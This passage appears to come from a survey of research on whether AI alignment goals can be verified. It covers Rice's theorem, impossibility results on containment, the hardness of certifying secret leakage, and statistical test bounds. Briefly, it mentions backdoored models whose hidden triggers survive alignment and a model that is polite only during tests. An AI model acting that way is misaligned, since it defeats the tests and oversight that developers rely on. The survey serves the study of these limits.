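Reading the earlier documents might reveal the side effect, but the link need not appear in any one of them. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the duck style then made the model recommend whisky in 64% of its answers to questions designed to bring this out, although no document had mentioned both the duck style and whisky.

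It is unclear how often ordinary training data create such links. The documents in these experiments state the connections very plainly. The instructions for writing the documents about a character who loves owls and acacia trees even specify that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on other animals had so little effect.

Prompting can reveal that two behaviours are linked without further fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the models to show one of a character's behaviours, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. Before fine-tuning, a developer could prompt the model for the behaviour she plans to train and look for anything unexpected in its answers. Hahm and colleagues also prevented the side effect by first training the model against the unwanted behaviour, which then stayed at 0% after fine-tuning.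 However, they had to know in advance which behaviour to remove.

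## Whether attainability can be decided in principle

Every known method of forecasting what steering will achieve is sometimes wrong. Better methods may reduce the errors, but some researchers argue that no method could remove them all. Mathematicians have proved that, for some questions about computer programs, no method can give the right answer for every program, and a language model is a computer program. But whether these proofs apply to a particular model depends on how much input, memory and time it has.

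### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no procedure always gets this right. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could then write a new program that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt when given its own code. If the checker predicts that it would halt, the new program loops forever, and otherwise the new program stops. When given its own code, the new program therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a perfect checker can't exist.

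Rice's theorem extends this to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on what a program does with its inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will insult its user, because such a checker could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I without printing anything and then prints an insult. The insult appears only if T finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether T finishes. The same construction works if the new program prints a story of medium formality instead.

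Many individual programs are easy to judge despite the theorem. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will never print an insult. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or a forecast that is usually right.

### How researchers apply the theorems to AI

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used this construction with harm to humans in place of the insult. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no such strategy exists if the machine can simulate any program and its inputs can be arbitrarily complex.

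A strategy that blocked every doubtful action would not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, because it would also stop some harmless actions, but it could still keep people safe. They also reject formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a specification. They say that it works only for restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would need a programming language that can express any computation. But a program written in such a language can still be easy to verify if it is as simple as a basic calculator.

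Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of such limits and mark which ones have proofs. They derive two from Rice's theorem: nobody can verify the behaviour of every intelligent agent, and nobody can always recognise a superintelligence's harmful intent in time. Yampolskiy has also argued that humanity cannot benefit from a superior intelligence while staying safely in control of it, but the survey lists this as proved only "under degenerate conditions". The proof relies on self-contradictory commands, like "disobey this order", and applies only to an AI that takes orders literally. The survey adds that the same argument would show that people can't control themselves.

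Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that complete guarantees of safety are impossible but probabilistic ones are attainable. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable". Their proof assumes a system general enough to carry out any computation. Their experiments measured changes of opinion as language models debated ethical topics, and did not test that assumption.

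### Why a single model is decidable

A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output does not meet the assumption. It can receive only finitely many prompts and write only finitely many texts. A program could run the model on every prompt and check for the target behaviour. If the model picks tokens at random, the program could add up the probabilities of all the texts that show the behaviour. The program would eventually finish with the right answer, so the question is decidable. The proofs that prompting is Turing complete don't change this, because computations of unlimited length don't fit into a limited context.

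Such a check is impossible in practice because there are too many prompts to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible prompts of ten tokens. At a billion prompts a second, testing them all would take about 200 billion billion times the age of the universe. There are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

Even a check of every prompt holds only for the way the software ran the model during the check. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in models and tested every prompt in small artificial sets of 4,096. For one of 48 combinations of secret and fine-tuned model, processing the prompts in batches rather than one at a time changed whether any prompt revealed the secret.

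### Whether a faster procedure exists

Recent theorems show that probably no method can quickly determine, for every model, whether some prompt produces a desired behaviour, even with access to the weights. Feng and Stiller proved that deciding whether some prompt of limited length reveals a secret is NP-complete, like the search for a working prompt that Yu and colleagues analysed. Certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete. A leaking prompt is short proof of a leak, but some safe models have no comparably short proof of safety unless NP and co-NP are the same class, and most researchers believe they are different.

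The difficulty of certification depends on the architecture. Feng and Stiller found a fast method for a restricted model in which each token first interacts only with its near neighbours and a single attention head then averages the results. Each stretch of the prompt contributes separately to that average, so a program can assemble the worst prompt piece by piece. Certification becomes co-NP-complete with only two layers that each attend to the whole prompt.

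*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) removes the limit on prompt length but keeps numerical precision fixed. It studies simplified transformers in which each attention head picks out a single token. Whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is still decidable, but in the worst case the memory needed to decide this grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. The shortest accepted input can also be extraordinarily long. Developers face an easier question because real models have limited contexts.

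*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists several similar results and cautions that they describe worst cases. The hard cases in Feng and Stiller's basic proof are models built to encode logic puzzles, and a trained chatbot may be easier to analyse. But someone could also deliberately make a model hard to check. According to *The Alignment Trap* (2025), for any alignment step that preserves a model's capabilities, one can construct a model with a hidden trigger that survives the step and remains cryptographically hard to detect.

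### Models with tools and external memory

The finite bound weakens when a model can use tools. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run a program and write a formal story once the program finishes. Whether the story appears depends on whether the program halts, so no procedure can predict the outcome of every such request. A model that can save notes to files and read them back is also no longer limited to what fits in its context, and with unlimited storage it could in principle carry out any computation. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) reaches its conclusion without external files, but for an idealised transformer that accepts inputs of any length.

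Real storage is finite, so the whole system has a finite number of states, but this is little help because a single megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 of them. A time limit is more useful. If the software always stops the agent after an hour, a developer can find out how it handles a particular request by running it for an hour. However, the tools' replies are also inputs, so a complete check would have to cover every web page the agent might read.

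### Building systems with proven properties

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem but argue that developers don't have to check arbitrary systems. They can start with operations that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Halting is easy to preserve this way because each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers also halts. Loops can break the guarantee, since an agent may keep calling tools forever. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to have a forced stop, such as a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.

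Halting alone doesn't make behaviour decidable, despite the paper's title. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and prints an insult if T has finished by then and a greeting if it has not. This program always halts, but it prints an insult for some n exactly when T eventually halts, and no procedure can decide that for every T. The inputs need a limit as well. The paper's example meets this condition because its network has L input bits, so a program can check all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest limits of around 2^80 steps as tractable, but a million machines each doing a billion steps a second would need about 38 years to run that many.

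Extending the approach from halting to politeness would be much harder for a trained network, because a developer would have to find a property that she could prove for each operation and that guaranteed polite text once the operations were combined. No single layer is polite or rude, and ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, not to make the network easy to reason about. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that researchers have so far done little work on verifying transformers.

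Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is to filter the output. A judge function checks each answer, and the software replaces any that fail with a prepared answer that the judge accepts. A story app could measure formality and replace any story outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 with a stock story inside it. Every user would receive a story that the scorer rates as medium in formality, but if the model never wrote one itself, every user would get the stock story. The filter guarantees that unwanted outputs don't get through, but it doesn't make the model any better at the task. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

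In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that checking one finite system settles the question only for that system. No procedure can decide for every safety specification whether it holds in all finite systems, and he argues that an AI which rewrites itself needs a guarantee that broad. A developer with one fixed model doesn't need such a guarantee, but the objection matters more once the model changes, because a proof about its current weights may not hold after further fine-tuning.

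### What a finite test can support

Since a complete check is impractical, developers test a sample. If a chatbot produces no insults in n independent trials, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, by the same rule that Wu and colleagues apply to a base model's failures. After 10,000 trials without an insult, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a service with a million conversations a day might still produce up to 300 insults daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without an insult.

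The bound, like the estimates of Cheng and colleagues, applies only to the distribution that the trials came from, so it does not cover users who try to provoke insults. Running the same prompt repeatedly also provides no new evidence if the software always picks the most probable token.

Feng and Stiller measured how much a sample can miss. They had tested all 4,096 prompts, so they knew that at least one prompt revealed the secret in 30 combinations of secret and model. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, miss every leak in about 41% of these combinations. This is consistent with the rule, which puts the leak rate below about 1.2% after 256 trials without a leak. That bound still allows 48 leaking prompts in the full set.

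A larger sample can't remove every doubt. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that behavioural tests can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same test results. For example, a model that is always polite and one that is polite only during tests would both pass a politeness test.

### Why unattainability is harder to prove

One working prompt is enough to show that a model can write a story of medium formality, but showing that no prompt works requires a proof. If the model picks tokens at random, the teacher also needs to show that her prompt works reliably. She can do this by applying the 3/n rule to failures. If all of a hundred independent runs succeed, the success rate is above about 97%, with 95% confidence.

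The same imbalance exists in training, with even more possibilities to cover. There are about 10^470,000 ways to fill a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 tokens each, without counting the choices of training method and settings. One successful run proves that training can produce the behaviour, but a failed run may have failed only because it was too short, as Sun and colleagues found with their robot puzzles.

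The reverse is true of targets that contain the word "never", as many safety requirements do. If a developer wants a model that never reveals a password, a single prompt can prove that she has failed, but proving that she has succeeded requires an argument about all prompts.

Some proofs do cover every input, by using a property that all the inputs share. One example is Bhargava and colleagues' bound on short prompts, but it concerns a single attention layer. Another is the zero-probability limit on reward training with a KL penalty, which concerns an idealised training objective. For an ordinary request to a complete chatbot, a developer who suspects that the behaviour is out of reach will usually have only failed attempts as evidence.
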